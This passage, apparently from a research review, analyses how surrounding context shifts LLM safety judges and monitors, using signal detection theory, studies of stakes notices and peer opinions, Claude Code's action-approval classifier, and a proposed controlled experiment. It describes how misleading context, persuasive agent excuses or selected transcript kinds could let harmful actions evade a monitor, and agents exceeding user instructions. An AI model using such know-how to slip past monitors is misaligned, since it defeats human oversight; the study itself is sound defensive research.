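Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether a judge becomes more lenient when told how a bad verdict would affect the model under evaluation. They collected 1,520 responses to prompts from the safety benchmarks HarmBench and WildGuard and the general benchmark MT-Bench. The responses were safe answers, subtly flawed or harmful answers, refusals and overtly harmful answers. Three judges classified each response as safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

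The baseline prompt was only "You are a helpful AI assistant." The others added a notice that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low safety scores would be permanently removed from use, or that models with high safety scores would be deployed to millions of people. The largest fall that the paper highlights was for the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses in the baseline and 23.3% with the deployment notice, a difference of about 15 responses out of 150. Gupta and colleagues had expected that notice to make judges stricter. Averaged over the kinds of response in the two safety benchmarks, every judge's flagging rate fell with every notice, by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points.

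#### Length and noise

Each notice added two sentences under the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". Besides stating a consequence, the notice told the judge that it was taking part in safety monitoring, an audit or a deployment decision. No condition added a notice of equal length without stakes, such as a description of how the results would be stored. A threat of removal and a promise of deployment had similar average effects, as one would expect if the extra text or the mention of an official evaluation caused the shift. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has taught judges to avoid conflict, but their experiment can't distinguish this from the simpler explanations.

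Gupta and colleagues also don't report repeating the baseline. DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of its verdicts would have changed even with the same prompt. In another setting, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of a judge's outcomes changed when the prompt stayed the same, although that judge was comparing two closely matched models. If 20% of verdicts on 150 responses flipped at random, the share of flagged responses would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2/150}$, or 3.7 percentage points. Most of the shifts that Gupta and colleagues report are no larger than that. The 9.8-point fall is larger, but they chose it as the largest of 72 shifts.

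#### The 72 comparisons

In their main statistical argument, Gupta and colleagues treat the results as 72 coin tosses, one for each combination of judge, safety benchmark, kind of response and notice. They count 58 combinations in which the judge became more lenient or didn't change, and put the probability of this by chance below 0.001. Their detailed results contain 56 such combinations. The judge flagged less in 46, the same amount in 10, and more in the remaining 16. Six of the 10 unchanged combinations involve refusals that one judge never flagged in the baseline, so its flags couldn't have fallen.

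The combinations are not independent, because three notices share each baseline. Suppose the four prompts have no real effect and the share of flagged responses varies only by chance. All three notices will appear to cause leniency whenever the baseline happens to have the highest share of the four, which has a probability of 1/4. With a separate baseline for each notice, the probability would be 1/8.

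A fairer count averages the three shifts for each of the 24 baselines, which gives 17 falls, 5 rises and 2 with no change. If falls and rises were equally likely, at least 17 of the 22 changes would be falls less than 1% of the time, so some evidence for leniency remains. The 24 results are not fully independent either, though, because the three judges read the same responses. Almost all of the evidence also comes from one benchmark, HarmBench, which has 11 falls and no rises. WildGuard has 6 falls and 5 rises.

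The count of 72 leaves out MT-Bench, where the notices made judges flag refusals more often in every combination. General leniency wouldn't explain that. Judges may have been using "unsafe" to mean "unhelpful" on these ordinary questions, since they flagged more than half of the refusals even in the baseline.

Flagging fewer responses also doesn't always make a judge less accurate. Gupta and colleagues describe the subtly harmful responses as ambiguous, so the correct verdict on many of them is uncertain. On the plainly safe HarmBench answers, the notices lowered one judge's false alarm rate from 10.0% to 7.3%. The study gives reasonable evidence that these notices can make some judges slightly more lenient on some material, but it doesn't establish that the stakes were the cause.

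### Other agents' opinions

When several agents discuss a question before one of them answers, a judge may read the whole discussion. The discussion can change both the answer and the judge's opinion of it. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separate the two effects by having judges rate the same final answer with and without the discussion.

Let $R(a, c)$ be the judge's rating of answer $a$ in context $c$. If $a_0$ is the agent's answer without peers, $a_1$ its answer after reading them, and $P$ the peers' opinions, the total change is

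$$R(a_1,P)-R(a_0,\emptyset)=\underbrace{R(a_1,\emptyset)-R(a_0,\emptyset)}_{\text{change in the answer}}+\underbrace{R(a_1,P)-R(a_1,\emptyset)}_{\text{change in the judge}}.$$

Suppose an agent's answer deserves and gets 5 out of 5, but wrong peers persuade the agent to write a new one that would get 2 if judged without them. If the judge can see those peers and gives the new answer 3, the score falls by only 2 points. The peers' influence on the agent lowered the score by 3 points, and their influence on the judge raised it by 1.

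The experimenters used 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. An agent answered a question, read six invented peer opinions that were all correct, all wrong or evenly split, and answered again. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, a classifier put average support for a chosen wrong answer at 14.2% without peers, 9.0% after correct peers and 32.6% after wrong ones. Wrong peers therefore shifted support more than correct peers did. When one of the wrong peers had a title such as "team leader", support for the wrong answer was 39.7%, compared with 25.5% when none did.

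Guerra and colleagues estimated a coefficient, $\gamma$, for each judge, which is positive if seeing correct peers raises the judge's ratings and seeing wrong peers lowers them. On the same questions, it was +0.64 for Mistral-7B, about zero for Qwen2.5-7B, and negative for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini. Six correct peers multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.9 for Mistral and about 0.7 for Gemma. Showing judges the discussion could therefore make correct peers look helpful to one judge and harmful to another, even though the judges rated the same answers.

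The coefficient $\gamma$ misses some possible effects because the statistical model treats evenly split opinions as having no effect, and correct and wrong opinions as having equal and opposite effects. For example, a judge that became stricter whenever any discussion was present could have a $\gamma$ near zero. In the terms used for earlier verdicts, $\gamma$ resembles $D$, the difference between favourable and unfavourable context, but the statistical model has no equivalent of $G$, the general effect of any context.

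The sign of $\gamma$ also doesn't show whether a judge was reasonable. Correct opinions could help a judge notice an error and lower its rating, or confirm a good answer and raise it. The coefficient can't separate these cases because it doesn't account for whether the answer agreed with the peers. The opinions may be useful evidence, because the judges were often unsure of the facts. The four open models gave known correct answers a 4 or 5 73.3% of the time without the official answer, compared with 97.5% when they saw it. But a judge can't tell from six matching opinions alone whether the experimenters made them all correct or all wrong.

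### Influences that the judge doesn't mention

Judges' explanations often don't reveal these influences. Marioriyad and colleagues found that no judge mentioned the "human" and "language model" labels in more than 2% of its explanations, even though the net shift on stories reached 45 percentage points. No judge mentioned labels for an author's age when evaluating stories. Some judges did mention other labels when evaluating factual answers. Qwen3-235B mentioned education in 76% of its explanations for factual answers, but in only 13% for stories, where education had its largest effect.

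Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for references to the stakes and report none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that the notices had an effect that reading the reasoning can't detect. But the search used a list of words and phrases, so it could miss a paraphrase. An exact zero is surprising because the list includes "consequence" and "production", which are likely to appear occasionally in thousands of passages about weapons, drugs and chemicals. Faulty software or missing reasoning text could also produce a zero. The detailed results contain only 3,460 of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 verdicts under the notices, which is another reason to check the records.

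A low rate of mentions also needs to be compared with the number of verdicts that changed. If a label decides 6% of a judge's choices and the judge mentions it each time it does, only 6% of the explanations will mention it. Neither study reports the more informative figure, which is the share of flipped verdicts whose explanations mention the label. For Gemma-3-27B on "human" stories, the net shift was 45 points and 1.5% of explanations mentioned the label, so most of the influence must have gone unmentioned. The gap could be much smaller with a shift of 6 points and a 2% rate of mentions.

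In Marioriyad and colleagues' format, the model gives its choice before its reason, so the reason can't have helped to produce the choice, and it may leave out what mattered without any concealment. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before giving its verdict, so the absence of any reference to the notice in its reasoning is more informative, if the search worked. The notice could still have affected the verdict, because, as the softmax calculation implies, it can raise the score for "safe" directly, without the model writing anything about it.

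A judge's mention of a label doesn't prove that the label affected its verdict, either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, yet its net preference was only 3 points. Explanations can also report an influence accurately. In the Zurich study, DeepSeek gave the author's nationality as its reason for rejecting statements about Taiwan. The Zurich press release recommends running an evaluation once with the source and once without, which measures the label's effect whether or not the judge mentions it.

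## What a shifted verdict does to a monitor's errors

Running a monitor with and without a piece of context shows how many verdicts change, but not how those changes affect the monitor's errors. Ten changed verdicts could mean that the monitor misses ten more dangerous actions, blocks ten more harmless ones, or makes five new errors while correcting five old ones, and each case needs a different remedy.

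Signal detection theory, which radar researchers worked out in the 1940s and 1950s, separates these cases. It assumes that every target has a score for how harmful it looks to the monitor. Harmful targets score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. The theory measures discrimination by d′ (d-prime), the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread,

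$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where the hit rate is the share of harmful targets that the monitor flags, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is its inverse. AUROC therefore depends on d′ but not on the threshold.

Fingerprint research shows why both rates matter. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, had 44 experts and 44 novices judge difficult pairs of prints. The experts recognised only slightly more of the matching pairs than the novices did (77% against 70%), but they wrongly declared a match for far fewer of the non-matching pairs (12% against 52%). That gives a d′ of about 1.9 for the experts and 0.5 for the novices.

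### A worked example

Suppose a monitor's scores average 0 for harmless actions and 2 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor flags every action that scores above 1.5. It misses 30.9% of harmful actions and flags 6.7% of harmless ones, and its AUROC is 0.92. The table shows the results for 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, first at these rates and then with the context changed.

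| Effect of the context | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 6,674 | 0.92 |
| Lowers every score by 0.5 | 50 | 2,273 | 0.92 |
| Raises every score by 0.5 | 16 | 15,850 | 0.92 |
| Lowers only harmful scores by 0.5 | 50 | 6,674 | 0.86 |

Lowering every score by 0.5 has the same effect as raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2. The monitor misses 19 more harmful actions, but its false alarms fall by two thirds. If only the scores of harmful actions fall, the monitor misses the same 19 additional actions with no reduction in false alarms, because it has become worse at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones.

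Overall accuracy is misleading here because almost all actions are harmless. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. When every score falls, accuracy rises from 93.3% to 97.7%, because the number of false alarms drops by more than the number of misses grows.

Context can also change individual verdicts without changing the total number of errors. Suppose 10% of the score variance within each group comes from context that pushes some scores up and others down. Switching between two such contexts changes the verdict on about 13 of the harmful actions and 4,570 of the harmless ones, but the monitor still misses 31 harmful actions and wrongly flags 6,674 harmless ones in each context.

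Real scores for harmful and harmless responses probably differ in spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three language models on telling facts from falsehoods and found that scores for the two had unequal spreads, with ratios between 0.52 and 0.84. If the harmful scores in the example were more spread out, with a ratio of 0.6, lowering every score by 0.5 would raise misses from 38% to 50%, a smaller increase than in the table.

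### Which kind of effect it is

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to model judges most directly. Five models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one of the user's criteria, such as staying within a budget, and one of the reviews always revealed the problem. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked them. The experimenters generated these accounts from a template, so they were not evidence of any real checking.

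A confident account made some of the models more likely to flag correct recommendations. Across the five models, false alarms rose from 39% of correct recommendations without an account to 60% with a detailed one. For Qwen3-next-80b, they rose from 58% to 96% when the account also included a claim of having double-checked a criterion. Two Claude models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

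Chen and colleagues conclude that the threshold moved while discrimination stayed about the same, with d′ between 2.25 and 2.68. The rise in false alarms is clear, but the evidence that discrimination held steady depends on very few verdicts. The models missed about four of 285 bad recommendations without an account and none with a detailed one. If they had also missed four with the detailed account, d′ would have fallen from 2.4 to 1.9, and the result would have looked like lost discrimination. Testing the models on errors they often miss would distinguish the two explanations.

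Some effects from earlier sections are easier to classify. Gemma-4-E4B flagged far fewer comments when it judged them in batches, but its AUROC was similar, so the change was mostly a moved threshold. The Wikipedia passages also seem to have moved the threshold when the guards judged requests, because they pushed verdicts on both harmful and harmless requests towards "safe". Models that judge their own patches get worse at telling working patches from failing ones, because their ratings rise most for the patches that fail. Random batches mostly cause scatter, and so do the misleading pictures, which changed many labels in ways that mostly cancelled out.

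Earlier verdicts in chutapp's AMEL experiment could lead to either more misses or more false alarms, because the direction of their effect is unsettled.

Many effects probably combine a shift in the model's threshold with changes specific to individual items. Xie and Alanwar adjusted the threshold for batches, which removed about half of the disagreement with single-item verdicts for two models on the harm task, and less in the other cases. The remaining disagreement was specific to individual items.

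### What each remedy can fix

To correct a moved threshold, the operator needs to choose a new one using the monitor's scores in the context where it will run. In the example, lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1 exactly cancels the fall in scores. Because nearly all real traffic is harmless, the operator can approximate this without labels by setting the threshold so that the monitor flags about 6.7% of traffic, which was the old false-alarm rate. Measuring misses still requires labelled harmful actions, which are scarce. These should also resemble what the monitor will see, since Khullar and colleagues found that fixed examples from other authors can make a self-monitor look better than it is.

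Recalibration also needs a score that distinguishes doubtful verdicts from confident ones. A yes/no answer gives the operator nothing to adjust, and a model's stated confidence may not help. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-next-80b's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma-3-27B's confidence was 15.7 points lower when it was wrong, a much more useful difference.

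A single threshold also can't correct a shift that happens in only some transcripts. Suppose the surrounding material lowers every score by 0.5 in half of the transcripts and has no effect in the other half. A threshold of about 1.3 keeps false alarms at 6.7% overall, but the monitor misses 24% of harmful actions in the unaffected transcripts and 42% in the affected ones. Anyone trying to avoid the monitor would choose the affected kind. The operator could set a separate threshold for each kind, but would first have to know which features of a transcript cause the shift.

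When a monitor loses discrimination, moving the threshold to correct its misses adds more false alarms. If only the harmful scores fall by 0.5, lowering the threshold to 1 brings misses back to 31, but false alarms rise from 6,674 to 15,850. A better remedy is to restore the information that separates harmful actions from harmless ones. For a model judging its own work, a separate judge in a new conversation can do this. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest having one model check the assistant's account and another judge its recommendation. This requires at least one more model call per action, and the new judge may lack evidence that the first one had.

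To reduce scatter, the operator can average verdicts over several contexts or judge every target alone. Averaging cancels random shifts but leaves any shift that all the contexts share. It also takes a lot of compute for what it achieves. Xie and Alanwar averaged the judge's probabilities over nine orders of each batch, and 49% to 60% of the flips remained, about as many as after a majority vote.

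In the worked example, about 13 harmful actions get different verdicts in different contexts, but even perfect averaging would reduce misses only from 31 to 27 at the same false-alarm rate. Scatter may therefore matter more for the people affected by individual verdicts than for the monitor's overall error rates. For example, a student whose grade depends on the order of a batch can fairly complain even if the average grade is right.

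Whether the detailed accounts are worth their extra false alarms also depends on how common harm is. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of the recommendations are bad, the accounts are worth using only when a miss is at least fifteen times as serious as a false alarm. If only one in a thousand were bad, as in the worked example, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as serious.

### What a monitor loses when it sees less

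Removing context to prevent all three kinds of effect can also remove evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer, because one of them included a price per square foot.

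This loss was large on a benchmark of claims and their source documents. Without the sources, three judges had balanced accuracies between 56.5% and 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%. With them, the same judges scored between 77.5% and 79.5%. The best judge without the sources did much worse than the weakest judge with them, so paying for a better model would not have made up for the missing evidence.

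A judge may need only a small part of the source. Given the most relevant 11% of the text, the judge still found 98% of the errors it found with the full source. Providing the wrong text can be worse than providing none, since a plausible but wrong document raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Accurate material can also reduce a judge's precision. When Kumar and colleagues put a correct reference summary beside a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from reading the article. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors, since a news story has many acceptable summaries.

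Anthropic faced the same choice with the model that approves actions in Claude Code. Adding the agent's prose and tool results made that model worse at catching the agent exceeding its instructions. The model missed the fewest cases when it saw only the agent's commands, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested, so Anthropic kept the user's messages as well.

The user's messages can also mislead the model. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. For instance, a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. An operator can't avoid this error by deleting the user's messages, because the model needs them to judge consent.

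Adding context can help as well. After outside testers found attacks that got through, Anthropic gave the approving model more information about the code repository, and the share of these synthetic attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Since the added information was relevant, the model probably got better at telling attacks from harmless actions. But a lower threshold for flagging would also have reduced misses, and Anthropic doesn't report how the change affected false alarms.

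Whether a monitor should see evidence about the user also depends on what happens after its verdict. Thompson (2023) makes this argument about fingerprint examiners in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*. Thompson counts information as relevant to examiners only if it changes how likely they would be to see the patterns they observe, either if the prints match or if they don't. A curved surface is relevant because it can distort a print. A suspect's confession makes guilt more likely, but it is irrelevant to the examiners because it doesn't change how likely those patterns are in either case.

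An examiner who hears about the confession may accept a weaker resemblance as a match, and may even be right more often. But the jury also hears the confession, and may count it twice without realising. In Thompson's model, an examiner is about 500 times as likely to report a match when the prints match as when they don't. Lowering the examiner's threshold by about a quarter of a standard deviation halves that ratio.

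The same problem arises if an operator suspends users after several flags and the monitor is stricter with users it has already flagged. In the worked example, a harmful action is about ten times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. If the user's history raises every score by 0.5, that ratio falls to about five, but a system that counts flags would give a flag the same weight in either case. A monitor that feeds such a system should judge each action without the history. If nothing else will consider the history, the monitor should use it as evidence.

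### Judging the target alone and then in context

An operator might try to get the benefits of judging both with and without context by judging every target twice. The first pass includes only the target and the policy, and the second adds the context. The operator accepts the verdict if the two passes agree, and otherwise has a person or another model review the case.

Forensic science has a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024), a handwriting expert using it would examine the questioned document before seeing the suspect's handwriting, and form an opinion of the evidence before learning other relevant information. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) notes that even relevant information can bias an examiner, and that the FBI moved towards this kind of sequence partly because it had misidentified a man named Mayfield.

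A language model can follow the procedure more strictly than a person can, because the second pass can run in a new conversation without the first verdict, while an expert can't forget their first opinion. Leaving out the first verdict seems wise, since a wrong earlier label made GPT-4.1 less accurate on the marketing messages.

Nobody seems to have tested this scheme on model judges, but the worked example suggests when it would help. If the context lowers only the harmful scores, as an agent's persuasive excuses might, the two passes disagree on 19 actions, all harmful, and reviewers catch every one that the context would have hidden. This is the best case for the scheme, and in practice noise would also make the passes disagree.

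If the context lowers every score, the passes disagree on the same 19 harmful actions and on about 4,400 harmless ones. Recalibration would recover those 19 without a second pass. If the context only causes scatter, reviewers get about 4,600 cases, and even if they judge every case correctly, misses fall only from 31 to 25. In every version, reviewers never see an action that both passes miss.

The queue could be longer in practice. In the experiments by Xie and Alanwar, single-item and batched verdicts differed for 11% to 20% of items on the harm and grading tasks. At those rates, 100,000 actions would produce 11,000 to 20,000 reviews, more than the monitor in the worked example flags in total. This may be an overestimate, because ordinary agent actions are probably less ambiguous than the comments and answers in those tasks.

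Human reviewers may also miss many threats when real ones are rare. In a coding study, Anthropic replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and the 1,053 paid testers blocked it only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. Full-time reviewers would probably do better than people trying to finish a coding task, but they would also see far more harmless cases.

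The first pass isn't an unbiased reference either. After Xie and Alanwar adjusted the threshold, single-item verdicts differed from the majority verdict of thirteen batches about as often as the verdicts from one more batch did. So a disagreement may mean only that the item is ambiguous.

The two passes may also disagree because the context was needed. A first pass without the context would approve an agent that copies the user's pictures into a folder, and a second pass that includes the instruction to steal them would flag it. For claims that depend on a source, the first pass would be close to guessing, so many of the disagreements would show only that it lacked the source.

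Claude Code already checks actions in two stages. According to Anthropic, the fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones, in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With the slower second stage, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Misses could not fall, because the second stage checks only actions the first has flagged. Under the assumptions of the worked example, d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the second stage probably improved discrimination as well as raising the threshold. This estimate is rough because the test had only 52 dangerous actions. Both stages read the same material, so the results don't test the value of judging a target alone.

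The two-pass scheme therefore looks more useful for auditing a sample of traffic than for deciding every action. Reviewers would need to see the context and look for a fact in it that changes what the action means, what it does or which policy applies. If they can't find one, the disagreement may be a juxtaposition effect, although it could still be noise. Rerunning the second pass on the same input would help tell which.

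## An experiment that would isolate the effect

No published study appears to have shown safety judges the same response after harmful, harmless and neutral material, then compared the changes in verdict with those that occur when the input is repeated exactly. Three studies have run parts of this experiment. Guerra and colleagues had judges rate one answer with and without other agents' opinions, but the opinions were about the answer, so they may have been evidence of its quality. Omar and colleagues changed the picture beside a fixed sentence but never used an unrelated picture. Alloula and colleagues gave safety judges explanations that belonged to other requests, but did not compare the changes in verdict with those from exact repeats. The face experiments can supply much of what is missing, because researchers have argued for more than thirty years about which details of the procedure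 matter.

### Carrying the film designs over

| Face experiments | Experiment on a judge |
|---|---|
| People rate the faces alone, to check that they look neutral | People rate the targets alone, and the judge gives repeated verdicts on them alone |
| People rate the scenes or photographs separately from the faces | People rate the contexts without seeing the targets |
| Some faces follow a neutral scene | Some targets follow neutral text of the same length |
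| An averted gaze or matching background suggests that the actor can see the scene | The prompt presents the context as earlier turns of the same conversation, or as someone else's conversation |
| Viewers see scene and face, or face, scene and face | The judge reads context and target, or target, context and target |
| Viewers rate valence and choose an emotion label | The judge gives a harm score and, in a separate call, a yes/no verdict |

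Experimenters need to check the faces first, because if a face already looks sad, they can't tell whether a coffin made it look sad. Mullennix and colleagues tested 70 faces on 18 people before choosing 18 of the faces. Szaszkó and Loebus dropped two of their 18 faces after the experiment, because students had chosen an emotion for them more often than "neutral". Deciding which items to drop after collecting the data can affect the result, so an experiment on judges should set its rules for excluding targets beforehand.

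Contexts can differ in more than tone, so raters should also score each one on its own for vividness and for how much its subject overlaps with the target's. The experimenter can then match the contexts on both. In the 2019 photograph experiment, the unpleasant photographs were also more arousing than the neutral ones, at 5.70 against 3.78 on a nine-point scale, so either property could have changed how the faces looked. A burglary plot is likewise more exciting than a furniture restoration, and it probably mentions locks.

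The face researchers never directly compared two-part with three-part sequences, but the comparison is easy with text. In the three-part version, the judge reads the target, the context and then the target again, as it might if an agent repeated a command after opening an unrelated file. Reading the target twice could itself change the verdict, so this version needs its own control with a neutral context.

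The experiment should collect scores and yes/no verdicts in separate calls, because a judge that gives both at once can base the second on the first. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), models graded essays on several qualities. When a model gave all the grades in one call, they tended to rise and fall together, as if they all reflected a single impression. Using a separate call for each quality halved this tendency.

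### Where the analogy fails

A person who has rated fifty blank faces remembers them and may guess what the experimenter wants. A model can judge each version of each target in a new conversation, with no memory of the others, so it has no way to detect that the same response appears in different surroundings. Omar and colleagues relied on this difference when they showed each human annotator a given phrase in only one condition but had the models label every version.

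Because the model starts afresh each time, an experimenter can also repeat a question exactly. A person who answers the same question twice may give the first answer again from memory, which makes people look more consistent than they are.

In both photograph experiments, participants rated each photograph before they saw the face, which ensured that they had looked at it. A language model judge should not rate the context first, because it would then read its own rating when it judges the target. If it gave the burglary plot 9 out of 10 for harm and then flagged the lock-picking response, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the plot or the rating had influenced the verdict. Earlier verdicts can shift later ones in either direction. People can rate the contexts instead, or the judge can rate them in separate conversations. The experimenter could also include the rating step as an extra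 condition to measure its effect.

Forty-four runs of one model also test only one judge, unlike a study with 44 student viewers. More runs measure that judge more precisely, but they aren't evidence about other models.

### The targets

The experiment could use about 1,000 model responses, each paired with a request and a policy that stay the same in every condition. At least five people judge each response without further context, and the model does so ten times. A response counts as harmless if every person and every model run passes it, and as harmful if they all flag it. It counts as borderline if the people disagree or the model flags it in three to seven of its ten runs.

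The two kinds of borderline target are worth keeping apart. If the people agree and only the model's verdict varies, the correct verdict is known and the experimenter can count errors. If the people disagree, a flip shows that the model is inconsistent but not which verdict was wrong.

The baseline needs new runs without context, because the runs used to choose the borderline targets would bias it. A target that the model would flag 20% of the time in the long run has about a one in three chance of getting three to seven flags in ten runs. Many of the chosen targets will therefore look less borderline in later runs, whatever the context, and an experimenter who reused the first runs as the baseline would mistake this change for an effect of the context.

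The clear targets show how strong an effect is. Even a slight shift in the judge's assessment can change its verdict on a borderline response, but a context that makes it flag a soup recipe has overturned a firm verdict. The face experiments mostly used neutral faces, so they rarely tested whether context could do this.

### The contexts

Each target appears alone, with neutral text, with text harmless in tone, and with text harmful in tone. For the lock-picking response, the neutral text might be ten turns about train timetables, the harmless text ten turns about planning a children's party, and the harmful text the plot about burglars. All three texts are the same length. Without the neutral text, the experimenter couldn't separate the effect of a harmful tone from that of a longer prompt.

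Each kind of context needs many examples, perhaps twenty. A single burglary plot might contain an odd phrase that happens to make one model's verdict harsher, and the experimenter would then have measured the effect of the phrase.

The experiment presents the same ten turns either as the user's own earlier messages or under a heading that labels them as part of an unrelated conversation with another user. Only this framing differs. Each target appears in seven conditions, six that combine the three kinds of text with the two framings and one without context.

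Whether a changed verdict counts as an error depends partly on whether the surrounding turns are presented as the same user's or a stranger's. Ten turns about burglary may be weak evidence if they come from the same user, but they are not evidence if they come from a stranger. A judge that changes its verdict only when the turns come from the same user may be reasoning sensibly, but one that changes it in both cases is harder to defend.

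### Checking that the correct verdict stays the same

Human raters have to confirm that the context leaves the correct verdict unchanged, but asking only for their verdicts isn't enough. The Kuleshov effect was first described in people, so a burglary plot may sway the raters too. Unchanged verdicts are good evidence that the context is irrelevant, but a change could mean either that the context was relevant or that the raters made the error the experiment is meant to detect.

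A second group of raters can help separate these cases by reading the target and the context together and trying to name a fact in the context that changes what the response means, what it does or which policy applies. The experimenter drops any pairing for which several raters name the same fact. More pairings will probably fail this check when the turns come from the same user, and the number that fail would itself be an interesting result.

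Instructing the judge to assess only the target response would define the correct verdict by rule, as Omar and colleagues' guidelines did. The experiment would then also test whether the judge follows that instruction, so it should include versions with and without the instruction.

The experiment also needs a noise floor for people's verdicts. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026) shows one way to measure it. Participants marked the emotions they associated with a word on its own and, after at least eight other trials, with the same word in two different sentences. The researchers compared how much these ratings changed with how much ratings changed on control items meant to stay stable. Safety raters could likewise judge some responses twice in the same context, days apart.

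#### Context that should change the verdict

A judge that ignored everything except the target would pass all these tests. Another set of contexts therefore includes a fact that reverses the correct verdict. For example, a message might mention that the desk belongs to a neighbour who is away. Some of these facts should make a harmless response harmful, and others the reverse. Weng and colleagues also paired these two kinds of test, changing a policy's wording and then its meaning.

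*Silicon Formalism* (2026) shows why both are necessary. It gave language models cases that researchers had earlier given to human judges. The experiments varied both legally relevant and legally irrelevant facts, with the legally correct outcome fixed in advance. None of the eight models decided differently when one party was more sympathetic, but the share of decisions that followed the law ranged from 100% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 50% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout. If the experiments had varied only sympathy, all eight models would have seemed equally sound.

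### Measuring the noise floor

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) ran a small control that anyone studying judges could copy. Six models had classified one another's responses to prompts that pushed the responder towards a questionable framing. With each response, the judges saw a note on what the prompt was written to test. Jalal-Kamali worried that judges could learn the expected result from the note, and had them classify 216 of the responses twice more, once with exactly the same judging prompt and once without the note.

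The exact repeat reproduced 96.3% of the original labels (8 changed), and the prompt without the note reproduced 86.6% (29 changed). Jalal-Kamali estimates the note's influence as the difference, 9.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.5 to 14.4. Without the repeat, the estimate would have been 13.4 points.

The influence was 5.6 and 6.9 points for two kinds of prompt and 16.7 points for the third, whose labels were hardest to tell apart. This fits the pattern that context mostly changes the verdict when the decision is close.

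The control doesn't show that the note caused errors. Knowing what a prompt was meant to test could help a judge apply the labels correctly, which would make the note relevant context. Removing the note also made the prompt shorter, and a third version with an irrelevant note of the same length would have shown whether the length mattered.

#### One noise floor for each judge

Noise floors vary too much between judges for an experimenter to borrow one from another study. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times at temperature zero and found flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7%. Five extra flips in a hundred would be far above the noise for the steadiest of these judges but could easily be noise for the least steady. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports similar variation among six current models. Their self-agreement over three repeats ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet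 5.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Lowering the temperature reduces the flip rate more for some judges than for others. In Yagubyan's tests, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

Unreadable answers can be mistaken for noise or for an effect. When Ayyagari let Gemini 2.5 Pro answer in free text, about 24% of its verdicts did not fit the format, so the later runs forced every judge to choose from a fixed list. A judge might also refuse more often after a harmful context, so the experimenter should count refusals in each condition. Deleting them could hide a real effect or create a false one.

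#### Why both contexts need repeats

Subtracting the flips on exact repeats from the flips between contexts seems the obvious way to allow for noise, but it can go badly wrong for close calls. Suppose a judge flags a target with probability $p$ in context A and $q$ in context B. One verdict from each context will differ with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, and two verdicts from A will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. The difference is

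$$(q-p)(1-2p).$$

If $p$ is 0.5, this difference is zero no matter how far context B moves the verdict. If B raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.8, the difference is negative, so a real effect would make the judge appear to change its verdict less often than it does from noise alone.

Repeating the prompt in both contexts solves the problem. Let $F_{AB}$ be the flip rate between the contexts, and $F_{AA}$ and $F_{BB}$ the flip rates on exact repeats within each. For a single target,

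$$U = F_{AB} - \frac{F_{AA} + F_{BB}}{2} = (q-p)^2.$$

$U$ is zero only if the context leaves the probability unchanged. Shifts in both directions add to its average over many targets, so opposite shifts can't cancel.

Jalal-Kamali ran only the prompt with the note more than once. If judges' verdicts vary more without the note, some of the 9.7 points reflect that extra noise rather than a change in a judge's usual verdict.

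### How precise the answer would be

Suppose 4% of 1,000 targets flip on an exact repeat and 12% flip when the context changes, for an excess of 8 percentage points. If the two rates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{1000} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{1000}} = 0.012,$$

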